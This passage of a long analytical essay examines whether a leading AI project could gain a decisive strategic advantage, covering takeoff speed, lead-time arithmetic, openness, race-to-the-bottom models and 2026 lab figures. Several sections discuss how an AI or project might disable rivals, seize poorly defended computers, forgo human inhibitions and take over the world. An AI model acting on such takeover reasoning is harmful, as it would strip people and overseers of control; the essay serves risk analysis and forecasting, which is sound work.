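It assumes that the second project cannot copy the first. Suppose spies, departing employees and published papers always let the second project catch up to where the leader was two months ago. If capability doubles every month, the leader is then only 4 times as capable instead of 64. But if capability doubles every week, the leader is still about 400 times as capable. To keep the projects close, the copying would have to get faster too. Bostrom thought it might even get slower, because a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. He compared such a project to a cyclist who has dropped so far back that the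 riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind.

The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, a six-month lead makes the first project only about 1.26 times as capable as the second when the first reaches the crossover. By the time the first project is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the second, still six months behind on the same curve, is at just under four times that crossover level. The leader is then about 260 times as capable as its rival.

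Two projects can therefore go through takeoff at the same time without staying close in capability. Bostrom described a year-long takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence when its rival is still three months from the crossover. The leader could use those three months to disable the rival.

The third difficulty is that a project can gain capability without gaining as much power. A project that can do 64 times as much research does not have 64 times as many factories or soldiers, and its rival may have nuclear weapons. The project may also start very small. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of the discussion of the second chapter, collects comments on a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.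 The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. It would produce about $10 trillion a year, when the world economy was producing nearly $80 trillion.

Someone objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone else if it could defeat their armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a very rich company's assets than the company was to conquer the governments.

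Another reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others pointed out that smallpox and many local allies had helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, replied that an AI could find human allies too. This is reasonable, but it means that the outcome depends on more than the size of a technological lead. A small lead could be enough if the enemy is divided, and the leader might still be vulnerable to retaliation even with a huge one.

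RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead. A country with better AI uses it to earn more and invests the proceeds in still better AI, until its rivals can no longer catch up. On this view, a country that develops the best AI but is slow to use it might not keep its lead.

### Why a leader might hold back

A project that could take over the world might choose not to. Bostrom's main example is the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It could have threatened to bomb any country that tried to build nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell supported threats of this kind for a time, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union.

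In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency and barred the great powers from vetoing punishment of violators. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easily outvoted.

It is uncertain how much the United States was giving up. One member of the reading group argued that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If so, American leaders may have held back partly because they could not have won easily. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive advantage.

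He gives several reasons why people hesitate, and why an AI might not:

- People value additional resources less as they get more of them. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. An AI that valued each extra unit equally would take that bet as soon as its chance of winning rose above one half.
- Many people follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, or stop when they have enough. An AI might have no such rules.
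- People cannot be sure how a seizure of power will turn out, and many revolutions have disappointed their leaders. A superintelligence might be able to predict the results much better.
- Conspirators have to worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could do the same again. A single AI with one set of goals does not have this problem.
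- Conquest is usually expensive and bloody. With a large enough lead, a country or an AI might be able to disarm everyone without killing anybody, or persuade most people to give up their weapons voluntarily.

The last reason applies to a human government as much as to an AI, while the others depend on the AI's goals. Bostrom shows that an AI could lack human inhibitions, but not that every AI would. Companies already try to train their models to refuse certain actions regardless of the benefits, though it is hard to know whether a much more capable model would follow such rules. If a group of people controls the AI, they may still fear betrayal by one another.

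### A gradual takeoff

In 2014, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change in capability would probably give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. But he doubted that the change would be so rapid. If it was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

Christiano developed this view in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), while working at OpenAI. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. He called this a slow takeoff, although it would be a moderate one by Bostrom's definition.

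He reasons that because many people are trying to build useful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The worse system will already be very valuable, and people will be using it all over the economy. The extremely powerful AI will then arrive in a world that is already growing fast, where competitors have systems almost as good. Likewise, an AI that is moderately good at improving AI should come before one that is brilliant at it.

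Christiano answered Yudkowsky's argument from human brains. Humans left chimpanzees far behind in technology after a fairly small change, he argued, but evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they are less likely to miss such an easy improvement.

A gradual takeoff can still be frightening. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Scott Alexander compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly lower than the one before. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

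The weak point in Christiano's argument is that people take time to put a new system to use. If AI research accelerates much faster than hospitals, factories and offices can change, the powerful AI could arrive before the slightly worse one has transformed the economy. By late 2026, AI was doing a noticeable share of the work at some leading laboratories, while the world economy was growing by far less than 19% a year. AI may therefore affect AI research before it affects the wider economy, which would leave the rest of the world less prepared than Christiano expected.

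### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff for the sake of argument. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more.

He borrowed the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least this advantage over the entire world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, three years should give the same advantage as 30 did then, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, about four months should be enough.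 Leads of this length are fairly common in technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a rival that had them would be much harder to defeat.

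Kokotajlo later explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had made a serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If the leader has kept 90 discoveries secret and its rival gains 30 a year, the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 a year, and the same 90 discoveries put it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret discoveries.

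Leads therefore shrink when progress speeds up for everyone. In the formula, L falls in proportion to D, so their ratio stays the same. A six-month lead with a two-year doubling time makes the leader 1.2 times as capable, and so does a one-week lead with a four-week doubling time. The factors of 64 and 67 million appear only if the lead stays six months long while the doubling time shrinks.

A lead could grow into dominance if each project made nearly all of its own progress. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. But if 90% of each project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks. Locality, the share of its progress that a project makes itself, therefore matters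 at least as much as speed. In a distributed takeoff, even very fast progress need not give anyone a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to become dominant. Secrets might also become easier to keep for as long as they mattered, because spying and leaking depend on people and institutions that may not speed up as much as AI research does.

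By then Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had expected. Christiano granted that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not expect a company to do the same, because a company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up sales revenue it needs to buy computers, while a government can raise taxes. Kokotajlo replied that he was thinking of a company that used AI to gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns, perhaps after the AI had gained control of the company. He had never imagined a company fighting the United States.

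### An explosion in software alone

If AI could improve AI without new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, the leader would depend much less on the outside world. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) centres on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research on it doubles.

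Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AIs that can work. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, ten doublings take less than three and a half years. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow. Eth and Davidson thought past software progress made a value above 1 a real possibility.

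In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden then gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At three years of progress per year, a six-month lead would be worth a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace, which is a large advantage but may not be a decisive one.

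These estimates are partly guesses, and much depends on whether researchers need more computing power to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and two reasonable ways of analysing the data gave opposite answers. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power in one analysis, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

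### What the laboratories have measured

In 2026, the leading laboratories began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work.

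But people still chose what to work on, and very little of the AI agents' output was planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

According to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

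The tasks AI does badly could limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work 100 times as fast and does nothing for the other 20%. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 20.8, which is less than five times as fast. OpenAI expected the main bottlenecks to be computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if accurate, it is well short of Bostrom's crossover, which would require the AI to contribute more than Anthropic's staff and the rest of the world combined, including the companies that design and make its chips. However, after such a large rise in six months, a low share at one time offers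 little reassurance about the next year.

Google DeepMind's findings were different. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. Its internal index of capability was rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In Bostrom's terms, if AI was adding a lot of useful effort and capability was still rising at the same rate, recalcitrance must have been rising too. Alternatively, the extra code may not have been contributing much to research. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, so the company's position may have changed quickly.

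The three companies measured different things, and none measured the doubling time used in the lead-time formula. A company that kept a four-month lead would be a thousand times as capable as the next only if capability doubled about every twelve days. These reports contain no evidence of progress that fast in 2026.

The speed of takeoff is also partly a choice. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and others), proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

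A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. If capability doubles every month, a leader that is six months ahead and pauses for two months drops from 64 times its rival's capability to 16 times. A leader that is only one month ahead falls behind during the same pause.

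## When sharing knowledge keeps competitors level

A project that publishes its discoveries gives up some of its lead without slowing down. Whether this prevents anyone from dominating depends on the technology. Yudkowsky described three possibilities in November 2008, in the comments under Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars":

1. The technology landscape is smooth. Nobody can dominate, even if the competitors share nothing.
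2. The landscape is somewhat steep. If the competitors share nothing, one of them pulls ahead by compound interest and dominates the rest. If they share, even the front-runner controls only a small fraction of the progress.
3. The landscape has upward cliffs, or progress is hard to share. The competitors may trade everything they know up to some date, but the next discovery gives one of them the option of taking over the world.

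He thought the landscape was probably steep for nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, and he expected cliffs for AI.

Openness can secure a balance of power only if the landscape is steep. On a smooth landscape, power would be balanced anyway. If there are cliffs, sharing keeps everyone level only until somebody makes the last discovery.

Yudkowsky's description of cliffs also covers a competitor that stops sharing but still reads what the others publish. Suppose five labs each make 10 discoveries a month and publish them all, so each has 50 new discoveries a month to work with. If one lab stops publishing, it still gets 50 a month, while the others get 40. After a year, it has 120 discoveries that nobody else knows about, and the other labs cannot make it publish them.

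In a post a few days earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined a state one day ahead in running emulated researchers on chips, in a world with advanced nanotechnology. Within two hours, the researchers might be thinking a million times as fast as humans. The state could publish its method so that everyone else could join in, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a trick for running ten times faster. At a million times human speed, researchers would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day, so even a brief deception could be decisive.

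### A two-week delay

Some invented numbers show how much the pace of progress matters. Suppose the leader would be six months ahead if it kept its work secret, and publication cuts its rival's delay to two weeks. The lead-time formula then gives these advantages:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Leader's advantage with a two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
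| Month | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| Week | 67 million times | 4 times |
| Day | More than 10<sup>54</sup> times | 16,000 times |

If capability doubles every two years, the rivals are close whether or not anyone publishes, so the landscape is smooth. If it doubles every month, publication turns an overwhelming advantage into a modest one, as on Yudkowsky's steep landscape. If it doubles every day, the leader is far ahead even if it publishes everything. A fourfold advantage is harder to classify, because it might be decisive against a weak rival but not against one with nuclear weapons.

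The delay depends on what the leader publishes. A rival that reads a paper about a new training method still has to train its own model, which can take months. If the leader releases the trained model, the rival can download it and run it within a day or so. If the leader's capability doubled every day, a one-day delay would leave it only twice as capable as its rival.

Sharing a model keeps competitors level only if the leader releases it as soon as it works. A lab that spends two weeks checking whether the model is dangerous gets a two-week lead, even if it never intended one. In a very fast takeoff, a lab might therefore have to choose between testing its AI before release and keeping its competitors level.

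### What makes a winner pull ahead

Earlier in November 2008, in a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson had tried to list the factors that determine how far apart competitors end up. He asked readers to imagine several firms making the next generation of a lawnmower or mobile phone, and to consider how much better the best product would be than the second best, the average or the worst. The larger these differences tend to be, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. He named fifteen factors, and publication affects only some of them.

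Openness affects information leaks most directly. The more firms can find out about each other's work, the more they copy whoever is doing best. Shared standards make the leaked information more useful. For example, a firm can adopt a rival's better phone battery more easily if both firms build their phones from the same parts. A lab that releases code for others to build on helps create such a standard. It can also lower legal barriers by letting everyone use its patents.

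Publication does not even out differences in resources. A firm with ten times as many computers as its rival still has ten times as many after both have read the same papers. Publication also does not keep competitors level when the first to seize something can keep it. Yudkowsky pointed out that any number of competitors can use a good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

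Hanson uses "lumpy design" for cases where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. In such cases, even if a lab publishes its crucial insights, whoever finds the next one gains a sudden advantage. Yudkowsky thought AI depends on a few enormous insights, which would produce these sudden advantages, while Hanson thought it depends on thousands of small ones, in which case publication can keep competitors close together.

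Adding competitors can shrink the leader's margin over the second-best firm while increasing its margin over the average. Suppose the quality of each firm's product is a random number between 0 and 100. With two firms, the better one leads the other by 33 points on average. With nine, the best leads the second-best by only 10. But the best firm's lead over the average quality rises from about 17 points with two firms to about 40 with nine. By bringing in more competitors, openness could make it less likely that one firm gets far ahead of all the others, but most firms could still be far behind the leader.

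Hanson advised anyone worried about one competitor dominating to promote the factors that reduce differences between competitors. This advice, given seven years before OpenAI was founded, is close to an argument for openness. He added that anyone who cared mainly about how good the winner was should want larger differences.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but thought it left out the most important one. He called this factor "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Unlike a better lawnmower, a better AI might help design its successors. He thought recursivity, combined with the way earlier wins help a competitor win again, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more of this advantage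 than human teams with good tools.

Yudkowsky also noted that competitors share more if they have similar values and expect gradual rewards rather than one enormous prize. AI projects with different values would be less likely to share their discoveries than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

### Expecting a total war

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that if people believe their rivals want total victory, and that one side's gain is the other's loss, they will stop cooperating and put everything they have into winning. Anyone can describe a new technology as a battle, because every new technology benefits some people more than others. Each side's preparations confirm the other's fears, so such a war can start simply because a substantial group believes it has started. One of the first things people would do in a war over a technology is stop sharing it.

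He wanted the companies that first developed emulations to seek profits and accept depending on one another, because each expected the others to do the same. He asked people not to treat talk of a total war as strong evidence that somebody was planning one. He wrote that governments had wasted a great deal of money on technology races because they are bad at guessing which races they can win and overestimate the benefits of being first.

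Yudkowsky replied that he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase and preferred "winner take all", which doesn't imply fighting. He also thought Hanson had the causes wrong. In his view, people were already in a winner-take-all situation because of the technology, not because they thought about AI in the wrong way, and he was not sure they could get out. A self-fulfilling prophecy was possible only on a steep landscape, where people who expect a race stop sharing and so allow one of them to dominate.

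Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had tried hard to reduce conflict over what an AI should do. He had proposed that an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, a standard he called "coherent extrapolated volition". Projects that accepted this standard would find it easier to cooperate than if one wanted a libertarian AI and another a social democratic one.

Hanson was not reassured, and answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or lets them starve. He compared a project that plans for its AI to take over the world to a person about to step on an ant. The person may not think of this as a war, but could get badly hurt if the ant is stronger than it looks and knows what is coming. So even if AIs could not easily take over, projects that announced such a plan could start a serious conflict.

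The warning is a reason to ask for good evidence before acting as if AI has cliffs, since a mistaken belief in them could destroy a balance that sharing would have preserved. It does not show that there are no cliffs, and Hanson did not say it did. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because competitors who wrongly believed the landscape was merely steep would keep sharing until one of them took over.

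*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states racing to superintelligence face a similar problem, a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither side race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 3 and being the only one to hold back at 0. It does better by holding back if it expects restraint (10 against 8) and by racing if it expects a race (3 against 0). In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by racing in both cases.

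The paper assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which is much like assuming a cliff. Even so, whether states race depends on what they expect of each other, so Yudkowsky was too quick to limit self-fulfilling prophecies to steep landscapes. Sharing technology might not help if there is a cliff, but states could still agree not to build superintelligence and find ways to check for cheating.

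### What openness does to the leader

In his paper on openness, Bostrom expected shared algorithms to make the race to superintelligence closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers could then run AI close to the best available.

A close race takes away the leader's option to pause. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the AI is finished. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to develop and test after the AI is fully functional. A team with a year's lead could do this work and still finish first, but a team with a two-week lead would be overtaken, perhaps by someone less careful.

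More competitors make this harder, because one reckless team is enough. If each rival has a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is about 10% with two rivals and 64% with twenty. Getting all of them to agree to wait also becomes harder.

The leader also loses the option of using a slower, safer system. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If a hundredfold loss of speed counts as a hundredfold loss of capability, and capability doubles every month, using the safe system sets the leader back about six and a half months. A leader that was a year ahead could use it for a while and stay ahead. During that time, it might find a more efficient safety method, or arrange enough global coordination to keep less careful developers from launching faster systems.

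These arguments support a large lead only if the leader would use it for safety, and the leader could instead use the time to take over. Bostrom accepted that openness made it less likely that one developer would monopolise the benefits of AI, and counted this in favour of openness. But he thought that, overall, a closer race probably increased the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

He thought people alive today might reasonably see it differently, because a close race makes it more likely that many people get some share of the benefits. In an enormously rich civilisation, even a small share might give a person nearly everything they could want, so a guaranteed small share could be worth more than a chance at a huge fortune.

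### The last insight

Openness could also help a small group gain control of the future, because secrecy leaves it little chance of competing with a large team. Suppose everyone works in secret, building superintelligence takes five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each of them within ten years. Bostrom's simple model treats the ideas as independent, so the researcher's chance of finding all five is about 1 in 128,000. A team of twenty, each working at the same rate, has an 86% chance of finding each idea and a 48% chance of finding all five.

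If other people have published four of the five ideas, the lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding the fifth, and the team has an 86% chance. The team is still nine times as likely to succeed, down from about 62,000 times before. If many individuals and small groups are looking for the last idea, one of them might well find it first.

Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It also leaves out the computing power needed to use the last idea. The danger is greatest if enough cheap hardware already exists for a new algorithm alone to set off an intelligence explosion. If hardware is scarce, openness favours governments and large companies. Anyone with enough money can easily buy computing power, and governments can control it to some extent, whereas a small lab might make an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms.

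Openness may strengthen the existing powers if hardware is the bottleneck, or help an unknown group overtake them if ideas are. In 2016, Bostrom did not think anyone knew which it would be.

A lab could try to avoid the dangers by publishing early and stopping later. If advanced AI is still far off, most ideas will have spread by the time it arrives, whether or not the lab publishes them now. But a lab that keeps the option of secrecy cannot credibly promise to share the final result, and such a promise is one of the main reasons for openness. Rivals who believed they would share fully in the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety.

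### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a mathematical counterpart to Bostrom's concern about careless competitors. It models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

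Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

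If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. The second team could win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the difference in capability. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until this is no longer worthwhile for the second team. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

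The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2, meaning that the range of possible capabilities is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make a disaster more likely, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and more rivals to worry about. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ (the importance of capability) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

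Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, chooses its level of safety for an average race, whereas a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Knowing nothing is always safer than knowing either one's own capability or everyone's. Of those two, knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

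Less enmity always lowers the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the five-team race, the risk drops from 60% to 20% with no information and from 67% to 45% with full information.

The model does not include publication, but its effects can be roughly estimated. If shared algorithms bring the teams' capabilities closer together, µ falls and the risk rises. Openness may also bring in more teams and tell them more about one another. But the paper recommends sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust, which would reduce hostility, e. When everyone's capability is known, only the ratio of µ to e matters. So if openness halves both, the risk in a two-team race stays at 42%. If it also attracts three more teams, the risk rises to 67%. By this reckoning, openness has to reduce hostility proportionally more than it narrows the gap in capabilities to make the race safer.

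These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a simplified model. The paper notes that real teams would have only vague information, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would adjust to one another over time instead of going straight to an equilibrium. The model also assumes that more safety always means less speed. In practice, a company may lose customers if its AI is unreliable, so some precautions could help it compete.

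The model's most important assumption for the debate on openness is that the first AI decides everything, and nobody else's AI matters afterwards. The model therefore describes what openness might do if that assumption is true. It does not show whether the assumption is true, or how safe a world with several AIs of similar strength would be.

### Computing power and open models in 2026

By 2026, many companies were releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Releasing weights is less than Bostrom meant by openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The companies with the most capable models mostly kept their weights and methods secret.

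Open models were nevertheless close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind the closed ones, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

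Any single figure is uncertain, because a test that is useful for one generation of models may be too easy for the next. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for every generation. They also looked at what people use the models for, and they think almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's open model of January 2025, but the open models of mid-2026 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

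Mozilla also estimated the gap using the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time people need to do them. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the length of tasks closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. By the lead-time formula, closed models could do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the lag stayed the same and the doubling time fell to one month, they could do tasks 21 times as long.

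The differences in computing power are much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. It was probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power.

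The shortage extends beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. American export controls limit how quickly it can catch up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Inner Mongolian site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

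So far, a large advantage in hardware seems to have produced a fairly small lead in time. Chinese developers were three to seven months behind, and should have been much further behind if computing power were the main difference between competitors. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, released a weaker open model than a Chinese company with restricted access to chips, though Amazon may have put less effort into it. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 but was not among the three companies that shared the lead in late 2026.

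Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies did not rely only on their own chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three things they got from the United States: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and answers from American models, which they used to train their own. Training on these answers is an information leak in Hanson's sense, even though the American companies never chose to share their methods. In November 2026, the US government and the leading American laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh pictures the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. If it does, that would suggest that leaks and smuggled or rented chips were keeping the competitors level, and that computing power matters more without them.

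Bostrom's prediction has therefore not had a fair test, because it was about a world in which everyone has the same algorithms, and the leading companies still keep many of theirs secret. But the evidence does suggest that competitors can stay close without the leaders deliberately publishing their work, at least at the speed of progress up to 2026. It is weaker evidence about whether there is a cliff ahead, since competitors would also be close together just before reaching one.

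Computing power may matter more once AIs do most of the research, as in Shulman's equation for emulated researchers. Publishing a model would not narrow the gap in how many copies each site could run. If each copy needed eight H100s, the Inner Mongolian site could run about 10,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 140,000.

The lags also give an estimate of how long a leader could pause. With Kimi 93 days behind, if a company stopped for the six months in Bostrom's example and open developers kept up their pace, a model that anyone can download would overtake it about halfway through the pause. Its closed competitors would probably pass it sooner.

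## Whether many AIs would hold one another in check

In 2026 the leading AI developers were a few months apart. If they stay about as close until their systems are far more capable than people, and none of them gets a decisive lead, there might be a balance of power in which AIs of comparable ability prevent any one of them from dominating or doing great harm. Altman hoped for something like this when he expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor.

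A balance among AIs does not automatically protect people. Five AIs could stop one another from taking over the world while all five gradually acquired the land, electricity and money that people need. For people to be safe as well, at least five things would have to be true:

- The AIs are of comparable strength, so that the others can stop one that turns dangerous.
- Their flaws are independent, so that they do not all turn dangerous for the same reason.
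- They do not form a coalition against people.
- Defence can keep up with attack.
- Some authority can enforce the law on AIs, including when the victim is human.

How much safer many AIs are than one depends heavily on whether their faults are independent. Suppose each of five AIs has a 10% chance of a fault that turns it against people. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000. If all five run the same code, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single AI. If half of each AI's risk comes from something they share, such as a training method, the chance is about 5%, and adding more AIs of the same kind hardly lowers it.

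### Drexler's shields

The idea that machines could police other machines is older than the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler considered machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Someone might release one that multiplied and destroyed living things. Drexler proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt such machines as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

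Drexler thought shields were possible because similar defences already exist. Cells still fight off viruses after a billion years of competition, police restrain criminals, and courts restrain other institutions. In each case the two sides are similar in kind, and the defender has prepared positions, local knowledge, stored resources and allies. He inferred that AI systems could control other AI systems too.

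However, he did not expect a balance of power to achieve this. His shields depended on a "leading force", which he hoped would be an alliance of democracies, getting far ahead of everyone else. If its automated engineers worked a million times faster than humans for a year, it could put a million years of engineering into the shields. It could also prevent its opponents from catching up. The shields would then only have to counter what someone could build secretly inside the protected territory.

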